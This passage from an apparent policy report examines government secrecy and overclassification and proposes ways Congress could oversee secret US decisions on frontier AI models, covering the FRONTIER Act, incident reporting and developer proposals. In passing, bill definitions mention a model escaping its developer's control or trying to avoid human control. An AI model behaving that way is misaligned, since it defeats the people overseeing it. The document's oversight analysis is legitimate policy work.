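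Officials may also speak more freely in private. The Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates provides unusually good evidence, because researchers can compare its meetings before and after it agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in a 2008 study that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman after the change. But Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, who analysed the transcripts by computer in 2018, found that less experienced members also came better prepared, and concluded that this probably outweighed the loss of candour. Intelligence officials discussing a weapon may behave differently from economists discussing interest rates, but the result gives some reason to doubt that eventual publication ruins a private debate.

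### How much secrecy is unnecessary?

Moynihan thought of secrecy as a kind of regulation that governs what people may know. A 1935 law made the government publish federal rules about what people do, but people can't see how much secrecy there is. In *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997), he told a Senate committee that "the citizen does not even know that he or she is being regulated".

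Officials reported about 400,000 new Top Secret designations in 1995. The Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification* attributes this to officials who give the benefits of classifying a document more weight than the drawbacks. The commission thought classifying so much weakened protection for the most important secrets, because people who handle too many classified papers become careless with them.

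Senior officials have guessed at the scale of the problem. Blanton (2005), in *Rising Tide of Secrecy*, collected their estimates for a House subcommittee:

- Carol Haave, a deputy under secretary of defense, suggested "50-50" for correct and incorrect classification.
- Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 2001 attacks, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he had read shouldn't have been secret.
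- Rodney McDaniel, a National Security Council official under President Reagan, thought that only 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets.

These people had read a lot of secrets, but none had counted a representative sample. Haave's estimate also includes documents marked too high, such as Top Secret instead of Secret, according to GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information*. The public couldn't read those documents at the lower level either. Secrecy News (2004) reported that Haave told the subcommittee people classified too much out of caution, not to hide anything.

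Reviewers who checked documents and decisions reached very different figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) describes an official audit of records that agencies had withdrawn from public shelves. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President* covers challenges by insiders, and the office's report for fiscal 2024 covers inspections and appeals.

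| Review | Result | Why the result may not apply more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of records withdrawn from the National Archives, 2006 | Auditors found 24 percent of withdrawals clearly inappropriate and 12 percent questionable | The records were historical, and agencies had chosen which ones to withdraw |
| Formal challenges by insiders, fiscal 2017 | Reviewers overturned 8 percent of 721 decisions, in whole or part | Insiders challenged only a tiny share of decisions; the six main intelligence agencies reported three challenges between them |
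| Decisions by the interagency appeals panel, fiscal 2024 | The panel released 20 of 33 documents in full and 6 in part | People choose which records to appeal, and many of the records are decades old |
| Inspection of classified documents, fiscal 2024 | Inspectors found errors in 34 percent of 161 documents | The most common error was a missing list of sources, which doesn't mean a document should be public |

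The result of a review seems to depend heavily on who does it. In fiscal 2017, agencies won 88 percent of the challenges from insiders, but the appeals panel fully upheld agencies on only 7 percent of the documents it decided, according to Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). The panel considered different documents, so the comparison isn't exact. Together, though, these reviews suggest that unnecessary classification isn't rare.

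The panel is also very slow. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 without a ruling, while about 1,200 were waiting, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take about 20 years even with no new appeals. One of the 14 had a case number from 2014 and concerned US involvement in Laos in 1961. Someone who appealed over the classified test of a 2026 AI model might not get an answer until the model was only of historical interest.

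Outsiders now have less data on the classification system than they did in 2017. That year agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and an estimated 49 million second-hand ones, and the government spent $18.39 billion on the system. The oversight office left these counts and costs out of its next report because it had trouble collecting reliable figures. It still has trouble with costs. Agencies reported spending about $300 million on clearance investigations in fiscal 2023 and $983 million a year later, and the office can't tell whether such swings are real.

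Too much secrecy can weaken security as well as accountability. Members of the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, have warned that excessive secrecy slows the sharing of intelligence. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the board also asked for the release of a 7,000-word summary of what intelligence agencies told presidents about al-Qaeda in the three years before the September 2001 attacks. The commission that investigated the attacks had wanted the public to see the summary.

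Secrecy may be especially harmful in technical fields. According to Senate testimony by Goitein (2023), a 1970 Defense Department task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz concluded that the government could usefully cut classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent. The task force warned that such secrecy could do more harm than good by "stifling critical discussion and review". Classifying AI research would create the same problem, since researchers often find errors by trying to reproduce each other's results.

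### Hiding experiments to avoid lawsuits

Investigators can rarely prove that officials used secrecy to protect themselves, but internal papers proved this for some radiation experiments. In the 1940s, doctors working with the atomic bomb programme injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body absorbed and excreted it. President Bill Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) in 1994 to investigate these and other experiments, and it reported in 1995.

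The Atomic Energy Commission decided in 1947 to keep documents secret if they mentioned human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994) quotes the memo that set out this policy. In public, the commission's officials maintained that only national security justified secrecy.

ACHRE found that the rules for secrecy were also secret. In 1947 a medical board at the Atomic Energy Commission made patients' informed consent a condition for declassifying an experiment. Officials then apparently used this rule, which was meant to protect patients, to hide some experiments in which doctors had not obtained consent.

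Officials sometimes restricted information without classifying it, telling some researchers to keep unclassified information from the press and public. People collecting bones from stillborn infants for fallout research used a cover story. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), scientists based widely used plutonium safety procedures on data from the plutonium injections, but the public couldn't get the report on those injections until 1971.

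The committee also found that some of the secrecy was justified, and that since about 1950 the government had very rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people. Its evidence about motives is strong because officials wrote them down, but it covers only one programme and can't show how often officials elsewhere acted for the same reasons. Current rules forbid classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but the 1947 officials also had a public standard, and outsiders needed almost half a century and a presidential inquiry to prove that they had ignored it.

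### Do closed groups decide badly?

The psychologist Irving Janis argued in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that close-knit groups under pressure can value agreement so highly that they stop testing their assumptions. One of his main examples was the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, in which Cuban forces defeated about 1,400 CIA-trained exiles within three days. To keep the plan secret, officials had excluded the CIA's intelligence analysts and the State Department's Cuba specialists. President Kennedy later told an editor of *The New York Times* that the paper might have saved him from a huge mistake by printing more about the operation.

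Kennedy and many of the same advisers did much better in the Cuban missile crisis, 18 months after the Bay of Pigs, although they deliberated in secret for almost a week. Advisers challenged each other's plans, sometimes without the president in the room, and heard from outside specialists. Janis considered this a model of careful decision-making. Secrecy therefore doesn't always lead to groupthink, but it gives a leader an easy reason to exclude people who might object.

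In 1987 Janis, Gregory Herek and Paul Huth rated how US leaders had handled 19 international crises, looking for defects such as ignoring alternatives or failing to examine risks. The more defects they found, the worse the crisis tended to end for the United States. But leaders handled most of these crises privately, so the study can't show whether open groups would have done better. In experiments, usually with students working on invented problems, groups tend to consider more options when their leader invites disagreement. Friendship between members has had less consistent effects.

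Later scholars have also questioned Janis's examples. Roderick Kramer argued in 1998 that Kennedy's political worries explained the Bay of Pigs better than groupthink did. He drew on newly declassified records that had been unavailable to the researchers who developed the original theory.

The research supports the fairly modest conclusion that a secret group needs members who know the subject and can safely disagree. People new to secret work have found serious errors in it, as when a second set of lawyers reviewed warrantless surveillance and when Pentagon civilians read the nuclear target lists. The NSA's director must consult three officials about a covered frontier model. All three work for the same president, and none has to be an expert on frontier models.

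### Do democracies with stronger oversight perform better?

In *A Boom with Review* (2012), the political scientist Michael Colaresi compared democracies' ability to investigate their own security policies. He built a dataset on legislatures' oversight powers, freedom of information laws that cover national security, and press freedom. Democracies with stronger institutions of this kind were more likely to win international disputes than those with weaker ones.

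Colaresi's explanation depends on what he calls retrospective oversight. A government can keep a plan secret if the public expects to learn about it later. Citizens then have more reason to support an operation they can't yet judge, and leaders have more reason to avoid actions they would have to defend afterwards. In his 2014 book, he also found that countries with this kind of oversight spent more on their armed forces and had more public support for military action.

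The results are good evidence against the claim that oversight usually makes a democracy weak. They are weaker evidence that oversight causes success, because countries with powerful legislatures and a free press may also have richer economies or better-run armies. Winning a dispute also doesn't prove that a government was wise to enter it. Bell and Machain's *Democracy, Transparency, and Secrecy in Crisis* (2018) points out that nobody had yet shown that democracies with more retrospective oversight can keep more of their foreign policy secret.

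The theory also depends on people wanting to know. Helga Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, wrote in a review of Colaresi's book that both citizens and politicians often prefer not to hear about covert operations. Some insiders regret this because it leaves them to carry the responsibility alone.

### Secret successes are hard to count

Any comparison of secrecy's benefits and harms relies on a public record skewed toward failures. Scandals produce inquiries, trials and books, while successful operations may stay classified so that officials can reuse the methods. The Moynihan Commission had to draw its examples of wartime success largely from the Second World War because most of the recent ones were still secret.

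Britain kept secret until the 1970s that it had decrypted German Enigma messages. Historians writing about the war before that gave too little credit to intelligence, and to the secrecy that stopped Germany from changing its ciphers. Successes with AI could also stay hidden. If the NSA found that a model could disable hospital systems and had the flaw repaired before anyone attacked, it might never tell the public.

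Officials can't easily cite secret successes to defend the system, which is unfair to them. But they can also claim successes that the public can't check, as the CIA did when it credited its interrogation programme with stopping attacks. An independent investigator who can read the files is the best remedy for both problems.

### Can citizens agree to a secret policy?

Even if secrecy produced excellent decisions, it would still be a problem in a democracy, where citizens are supposed to be able to accept or reject what the government does in their name. They can't do that for a policy they have never heard of. But some policies they would support work only if outsiders don't know the details.

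The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that officials may keep a policy's details secret if the public can debate the decision to keep them secret. For example, a town can openly decide that its police should use unmarked cars and never publish the number plates. The drivers the police catch had a chance to object to the policy. The Atomic Energy Commission's rules on human experiments would fail this test, because the public didn't know the real reasons for secrecy and so couldn't debate them.

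Rahul Sagar, also a political theorist, doubted in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that any overseer can reliably check whether officials follow the publicly agreed rules. Judges often lack the knowledge to question a security claim. Legislators can look at the secrets, but they also work in secret, so the public has to trust them. Leaks can reveal what judges and legislators have missed, but leakers choose what to reveal, may have their own motives, and can't easily be held responsible if they stay anonymous. Sagar thought democracies would have to tolerate some leaking anyway, because the official checks aren't reliable enough.

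#### A secret capability threshold

The threshold in Executive Order 14409 partly meets Thompson's condition, because the public knows it exists and critics have objected to it. But officials have said little publicly about why the threshold needs as much secrecy as the test tasks, and people can't properly debate the decision to hide it without that explanation.

Sagar's doubt would remain even if Congress debated the issue and agreed to a secret threshold. If an inspector then announced that the NSA had treated every company equally, the public would have to trust both the inspector and the NSA, and the inspector might have needed the NSA's help to understand the results. Outside researchers could check part of the claim by comparing models on sale, but only if they knew which ones the government had delayed.

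#### A secret list of trusted partners

The government announced that it would choose trusted partners but hasn't disclosed their names. To satisfy Thompson, officials would have to defend their reasons for hiding the names, and probably also their criteria for choosing the partners. Publishing a rule that partners must run essential services and be able to guard the model wouldn't help a criminal find any particular hospital.

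Favouritism is the obvious danger with a list like this. Officials might approve companies that had supported the president and reject their competitors. A legislator could notice that without knowing much about AI, so the list is easier to check than the threshold. But the public would have little reason to be reassured if a legislator from the president's party reported nothing wrong. A leaker might work for a rejected company and release only the names that looked suspicious.

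Delayed publication would answer part of Sagar's objection here. The names lose much of their value to criminals once the model is on general sale, perhaps only weeks later, and journalists could then compare the list with what the legislator had reported. Officials would have a better reason to keep the test secret for longer, because they may want to reuse it on the next model.

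## How could secret AI decisions be kept answerable to a legislature?

Members of the US Congress already have legal ways to learn about most of the AI decisions officials have made in secret since June 2026. But these rights belong to different committees, and few of the people who could use them understand frontier models.

### What Congress can see now

Intelligence agencies must keep the intelligence committees informed of their activities, so the committees can ask the NSA for its classified threshold and for any model's test results. But the NSA also defends networks, and its lawyers could argue that judging a commercial model is network defense rather than an intelligence activity. Executive Order 14409 doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't require a report to any committee.

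Legislators have a clearer right to information about export orders. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department keeps companies' licensing information from the public but must give it to a committee with jurisdiction if the chair or the senior minority member asks. The minority party could get much of the file on an order like the one to Anthropic without the majority's agreement. The committee can't publish confidential material unless it decides that withholding the material is contrary to the national interest. An ordinary member who writes a letter, as Rep. Liccardo did in June, has no such right to the information.

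No single committee oversees all of the government's AI work. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes how the June directives divided that work among executive offices, and different committees supervise those offices.

| Work | Main office | Main committees in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models are covered | NSA | Intelligence and armed services |
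| Running the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse | Treasury, working with CISA | Financial services, banking and homeland security |
| Civilian testing | CAISI | House Science and Senate Commerce |
| Export orders | Bureau of Industry and Security | House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking |
| Military use | Pentagon | Armed services |

A senator on the Commerce Committee could learn CAISI's assessment of a model without hearing what the NSA found in it. Unlike House members, senators have each been able to have one personal aide cleared for compartmented intelligence since 2021. That aide may have to cover every classified subject the senator deals with, from submarines to AI.

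The executive branch is short of experts too. Horizon reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director has a few dozen staff and that CISA lost about a third of its workforce in a year. Horizon recruits technical experts for government jobs, so it has an interest in emphasising the shortage. Still, a small office would have trouble testing models and briefing half a dozen committees at once.

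In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to form an AI Futures Steering Committee to study where advanced AI is heading, including towards artificial general intelligence. The committee must report to Congress's defence committees by 31 January 2027. Its members are senior Pentagon officials, so the report will give legislators the department's view. The committee has no role in deciding whether companies may release their models.

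By early August, legislators were complaining about the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026). On 24 September, Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers (Gold, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, 2026). Young sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, as does Ted Budd, who asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish its research. Their letters suggest that even senators with access to NSA secrets wanted more than committee briefings gave them.

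Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. They will then chair every committee in the table, which lets them schedule hearings and, in most cases, issue subpoenas. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale predicts that they will do both. But the executive can resist a subpoena for years. House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

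Any AI bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January will expire when the new Congress begins. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and President Trump can veto it if it passes.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which LawAI describes as a way to get reactions before introducing a bill. They developed the FRONTIER Act as part of that broader plan, according to Obernolte's office. They introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

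Under the discussion draft, developers would report accidents to CAISI, which would also license their auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act would give those tasks to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so senators apparently couldn't question a nominee before the appointment.

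The bill would give its most important power to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable danger that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Only certain causes count, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

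The procedure is in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If the secretary suspended a model on 1 March, the main deadlines would be:

- **4 March:** The secretary has to send the order, its preliminary basis and any technical assessment to four congressional committees. The papers must be unclassified as far as practicable, but can have a classified annex.
- **11 March:** The developer's time to request a hearing runs out. At the hearing, the secretary has to share all the information behind the order and show that there is enough evidence for it.
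- **10 April:** The secretary has to decide the case, if the developer waited until the last day to ask for a hearing.
- **15 April:** The provisional order expires unless the secretary has issued a final one. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and renewing it takes a new written finding.

The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but it could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The secretary would also have to report to the committees twice a year on all uses of this power.

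That is far more than Congress learned automatically about the order to Anthropic, but the public could still miss a suspension. The secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, and explain any redactions, but the bill doesn't require the secretary to publish provisional orders. If a provisional order simply expired after 45 days and the company kept quiet, only the four committees would necessarily know about it.

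The choice of committees is also odd. The four chosen are Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, and the House and Senate judiciary committees, with about 150 members in total. The list leaves out the intelligence committees, whose members and staff have the most experience with classified evidence, and the House Science Committee, which oversees CAISI. Sponsors could fix this with a short amendment.

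The FRONTIER Act would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order issued on that ground. But officials might avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign competitor. The rule would also do little about informal requests like the one to OpenAI in June.

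The bill leaves the NSA's threshold secret. If published test methods exist, the commerce secretary must use them before making a final finding, but the bill doesn't require the secretary to publish any.

The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside evaluator, which would report at least every six months. The developer would publish each report with sensitive parts removed. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the under secretary to check whether the developer had removed too much. A legislator or journalist couldn't request that check, and the reports sent to the government would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

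Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A separate Obernolte bill to put CAISI into law passed the House Science Committee in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

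### Telling ten leaders

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a narrower duty to report. The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about events such as stolen weights or a model trying to avoid human control. They would also have to report dangers they escaped only by luck. The department would set the thresholds for covered models through regulations, which agencies normally publish.

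The commerce secretary would then tell ten members of Congress, within 48 hours if the danger was continuing or imminent and within 30 days otherwise. The ten are the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees. Because chairs belong to the majority, eight of the ten would come from one party, whereas the Gang of Eight is evenly split. Republicans would have held eight of the ten places when Moran proposed the bill, but Democrats would hold them from January.

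The bill doesn't require the secretary to give the ten leaders a written copy of the report or let them share it with experts. Senator Rockefeller faced the same limits when he learned about warrantless surveillance. The companies' reports would also be exempt from public records laws, and regulators generally couldn't use them against the company that filed them. That protection could encourage companies to report honestly. Publishing totals wouldn't weaken it, but the bill doesn't require that.

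### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the executive order. The paper proposes that CAISI, once it has enough experts, test the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a model. The developer would publish CAISI's findings with its own response, and could release the model if CAISI missed the deadline.

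Publishing the findings would give legislators and outside researchers material to debate. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that developers would decide which passages to withhold as sensitive. Khan wants a regulator to hold the full version and someone to settle disputes over the missing passages. Khan also notes that CAISI's capacity would limit the requirement's strength, because an understaffed evaluator would keep missing its deadlines.

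In its June framework, Anthropic asked Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). Developers would also publish summaries of their test results and a risk report at least every six months (Anthropic, 2026). In October, however, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to legislators.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Anthropic's draft bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the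 payment didn't depend on the results. A federal judge would have the final say on stopping a model, according to the newsletter post *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

Going to court would force officials to explain themselves to someone outside the executive, but it would take longer than an order from the commerce secretary, and officials could ask the judge to hear the evidence in private. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic’s draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic told Politico that the draft represented its June framework, but after the criticism it said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

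| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What Congress would learn | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, for limited periods | Every order within three days, and a report twice a year | Introduced in July; not law by early December |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The bill gives nobody this power | Ten leaders would hear about each incident | Proposed in June; not law by early December |
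| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody; developers would decide | The findings that developers publish | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | Press accounts don't describe any duty to tell Congress | Company draft, under revision |

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have also been writing an AI safety bill, which Semafor reported was the only one with a realistic chance of passing before 2027. AI labs and advocacy groups were commenting on the text before the public could read it. Legislators often draft bills this way, but it lets companies shape a law on AI secrecy in private.

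### Publishing the rule but not the test

Export controls show that a government can publish a technical threshold and keep its own assessments secret. For decades, the rules have listed encryption key lengths and computer performance levels so companies can tell whether they need a licence. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests doing the same for frontier models. Officials would publish which hacking abilities, and perhaps what amount of computing power, trigger a review, but keep the test tasks classified.

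Companies can design products to stay just below a public threshold. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded published limits on both computing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia then made versions for China with slower connections, and officials closed the gap a year later. Because the limits were public, outsiders could see the gap and members of Congress could press for tighter rules. If the NSA's secret threshold has a similar gap, outsiders will have trouble finding it.

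Computing power is a particularly easy measure to get around because, as De Mooy explains, developers can make a model more capable with further training that uses little computing power. A published number would therefore work best as a first screen, followed by secret tests of what the model can do.

The Commerce Department can also bypass its own published rules with an "is-informed letter", like the one it sent Anthropic in June. An AI law with a published threshold would need to limit such exceptions, or at least make officials report them to Congress.

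Decisions about software flaws follow a different kind of public rule. When the NSA or another agency finds a flaw that nobody else seems to know about, it can tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for spying. Keeping it is risky. In 2017 hackers released an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, and the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, used that tool.

The White House published a charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process that November. The charter names the agencies that take part, including civilian ones such as Commerce and Treasury, and lists what they must consider, such as how many people use the software and how likely others are to find the flaw. A board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. If it keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year. Because these rules are public, anyone can criticise the process without knowing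 about any of the flaws.

A 2019 law requires an annual report to the intelligence committees, with some totals in an unclassified appendix. The journalist Kim Zetter reported the first public figures in February 2025. Agencies had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including 10 that had been through the process in earlier years. The appendix doesn't include the number they kept secret, so the public can't tell whether they disclosed nearly all the flaws or only a small part. The committees may get that number in the classified report.

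A similar AI report would need to give both the number of models officials had reviewed and the number they had delayed, because three delays out of four reviews would mean something very different from three out of forty. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process allows some exceptions, such as when an agreement with a foreign partner restricts disclosure, so a total can look complete while leaving out difficult cases.

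### What each reform would fix

Congress failed to supervise past secret programmes because officials didn't tell members about them, members couldn't judge what they heard, or members knew enough to act and didn't. A reform that fixes one of these problems may do nothing about the others.

| Reform | Officials don't tell Congress | Members can't judge what they hear | Members don't act |
|---|---|---|---|
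| Joint committee with technical staff | Helps if the law gives it a right to documents | Helps most | Uncertain; members may become protective of the programme |
| Unclassified summaries | Helps all members and the public | Helps a little, because outsiders can interpret them | Helps by creating public pressure |
| Inspectors general and auditors | Helps find what officials left out | Helps if they hire AI specialists | Helps little; they can usually only recommend changes |
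| Cleared outside challengers | Helps little | Helps, if they see the evidence | Helps if legislators receive their objections |
| Time limits, then automatic release | Helps if officials must justify an extension | Doesn't help | Doesn't depend on Congress acting |
| Expiry dates | Helps only if renewal requires a report | Doesn't help | Helps by forcing a vote |
| Appeals for developers | Helps if the case is public | Helps by bringing in the company's experts | A judge can act even if Congress doesn't |

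#### A joint committee

A joint committee on AI could combine work that now belongs to half a dozen committees. Its staff could include engineers with clearances, who would read test results and tell members when an official's explanation didn't make sense. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did this for nuclear weapons, though it became too close to the industry. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission suggested a similar committee for intelligence, but Congress didn't create one. Existing chairs would have to give up some authority, which few want to do.

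Congress could hire engineers without reorganising its committees. From 1972 to 1995 it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which explained technical subjects to members of both parties. The office also studied secret programmes, including President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. The Pentagon's security review delayed the public version of that study for months, and the office published it without some of its chapters. Members could still read the classified version. A new office could study NSA test results in the same way, but it would need a deadline for the security review.

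#### Published summaries and statistics

Unclassified summaries would reach the most people. De Mooy recommends annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided, as well as prompt public notice when they restrict a model.

US intelligence agencies already publish figures about their surveillance. They reported up to 3.4 million FBI searches for 2021 for information about Americans in data collected for foreign intelligence, and about 204,000 for 2022 on the same basis. The FBI had tightened its rules before the first figure came out, so publication didn't cause the whole drop. But critics in Congress could use the figures in the debate about renewing the surveillance law without knowing whom the FBI had searched for.

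A required summary can easily be useless, because an official can technically satisfy the law by writing that a review "considered relevant risks." A statute that specifies which numbers to publish is harder to satisfy with an empty sentence.

#### Inspectors and auditors

An inspector general could check a summary's accuracy against the classified file. De Mooy would require officials to notify an inspector general or Congress whenever they miss a reporting deadline. But the president can dismiss many inspectors general. President Trump removed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

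The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the president can't replace its investigators. But its access is limited, because a 2011 intelligence directive that tells agencies to cooperate with GAO also lets them withhold information on some core intelligence activities. The FRONTIER Act assigns GAO a yearly study of the market for outside evaluators but not a review of the secretary's emergency orders. Congress could add that review and state in the law that GAO may read the NSA's benchmark.

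#### Outsiders with clearances

Inspectors and auditors would not necessarily try to prove the NSA wrong. In 2015, Congress created a role for outsiders to argue against the government at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, after Edward Snowden's leak showed that judges had heard only the government's side. The court keeps a list of these outsiders, who have security clearances and in some cases technical expertise. It normally appoints one if a case raises a new or important legal question, but can decline if it finds the appointment inappropriate.

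For AI, a few university researchers with clearances could receive the test and the model and look for mistakes. According to congress.wiki, a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would arrange "classified, independent third-party assessments" where feasible, along with blind evaluations. Testers who didn't know which company had made a model would find it harder to favour that company. The researchers would need a right to send their objections to Congress, since officials could otherwise withhold findings they disliked.

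#### Deadlines, expiry dates and appeals

Under US merger law, companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can proceed unless officials ask for more information or go to court. De Mooy proposes a similar default for frontier models. Officials who wanted to hold a model back for longer would have to cite a legal power and give their reasons.

This would prevent officials from delaying a model indefinitely without explanation. It could also allow a dangerous model to be released because the NSA was temporarily short of testers. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would reduce that risk, since the commerce secretary could still block the release for 45 days on preliminary evidence.

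Expiry dates make Congress vote again, but the vote is only useful if members know what they are renewing. Congress twice renewed the law behind the bulk collection of telephone records while most Americans knew nothing about the programme. De Mooy suggests ending the government's review powers if officials repeatedly fail to report, unless Congress votes to continue them. This would give officials who want to keep those powers a reason to report.

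A developer's appeal would bring in people who know the model and want to find a mistake in the government's test. It would not help a hospital that wanted early access to a model, or people endangered by a model that officials had wrongly approved. It also wouldn't reveal agreements that both the company and the officials liked.

### Leaks, delay and capture

Officials may object that wider access will lead to leaks. The Congressional Research Service warned that putting sensitive model details in federal systems would make those systems a target, and copies in Congress would add to the danger. Congressional staff have also broken secrecy rules or lied about their contacts. James Wolfe, who was responsible for security at the Senate Intelligence Committee, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his dealings with reporters.

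Legislators could check whether the NSA treated two companies alike without seeing a model's weights or a working attack. They could read a short report in a secure room while the sensitive files stayed at the agency. Restricting access to a few executive officials and contractors doesn't prevent leaks, as Edward Snowden, a contractor, showed.

Delay is a more serious objection if Congress must approve a decision in advance, but most of the proposals don't require that. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary suspend a model immediately and tell Congress within three days, and the order stays in force while the developer asks for a hearing. An inspector general can examine the file afterwards. Writing reports would take officials some time, but an agency that can't explain why it restricted a model may not have a good enough reason.

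Capture is the hardest objection to answer, because only a few companies understand the most capable models. Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their own evaluators, and an evaluator that depends on one company's fees may hesitate to report bad news. Khan suggests that a government body could do the assessments instead, since there are only about five frontier labs. That body would still need to hire people from the labs, some of whom might hope to return.

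Politico reported in 2023 that a network financed largely by the foundation Open Philanthropy was placing AI advisers in congressional offices through fellowships run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics worried that the advisers would promote the foundation's concerns about AI, while Horizon said the advisers worked for the offices that hosted them. Members who can't afford experts may still be better off with these advisers than with none. Congress could also pay for its own experts, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $20 million a year when Congress closed it.
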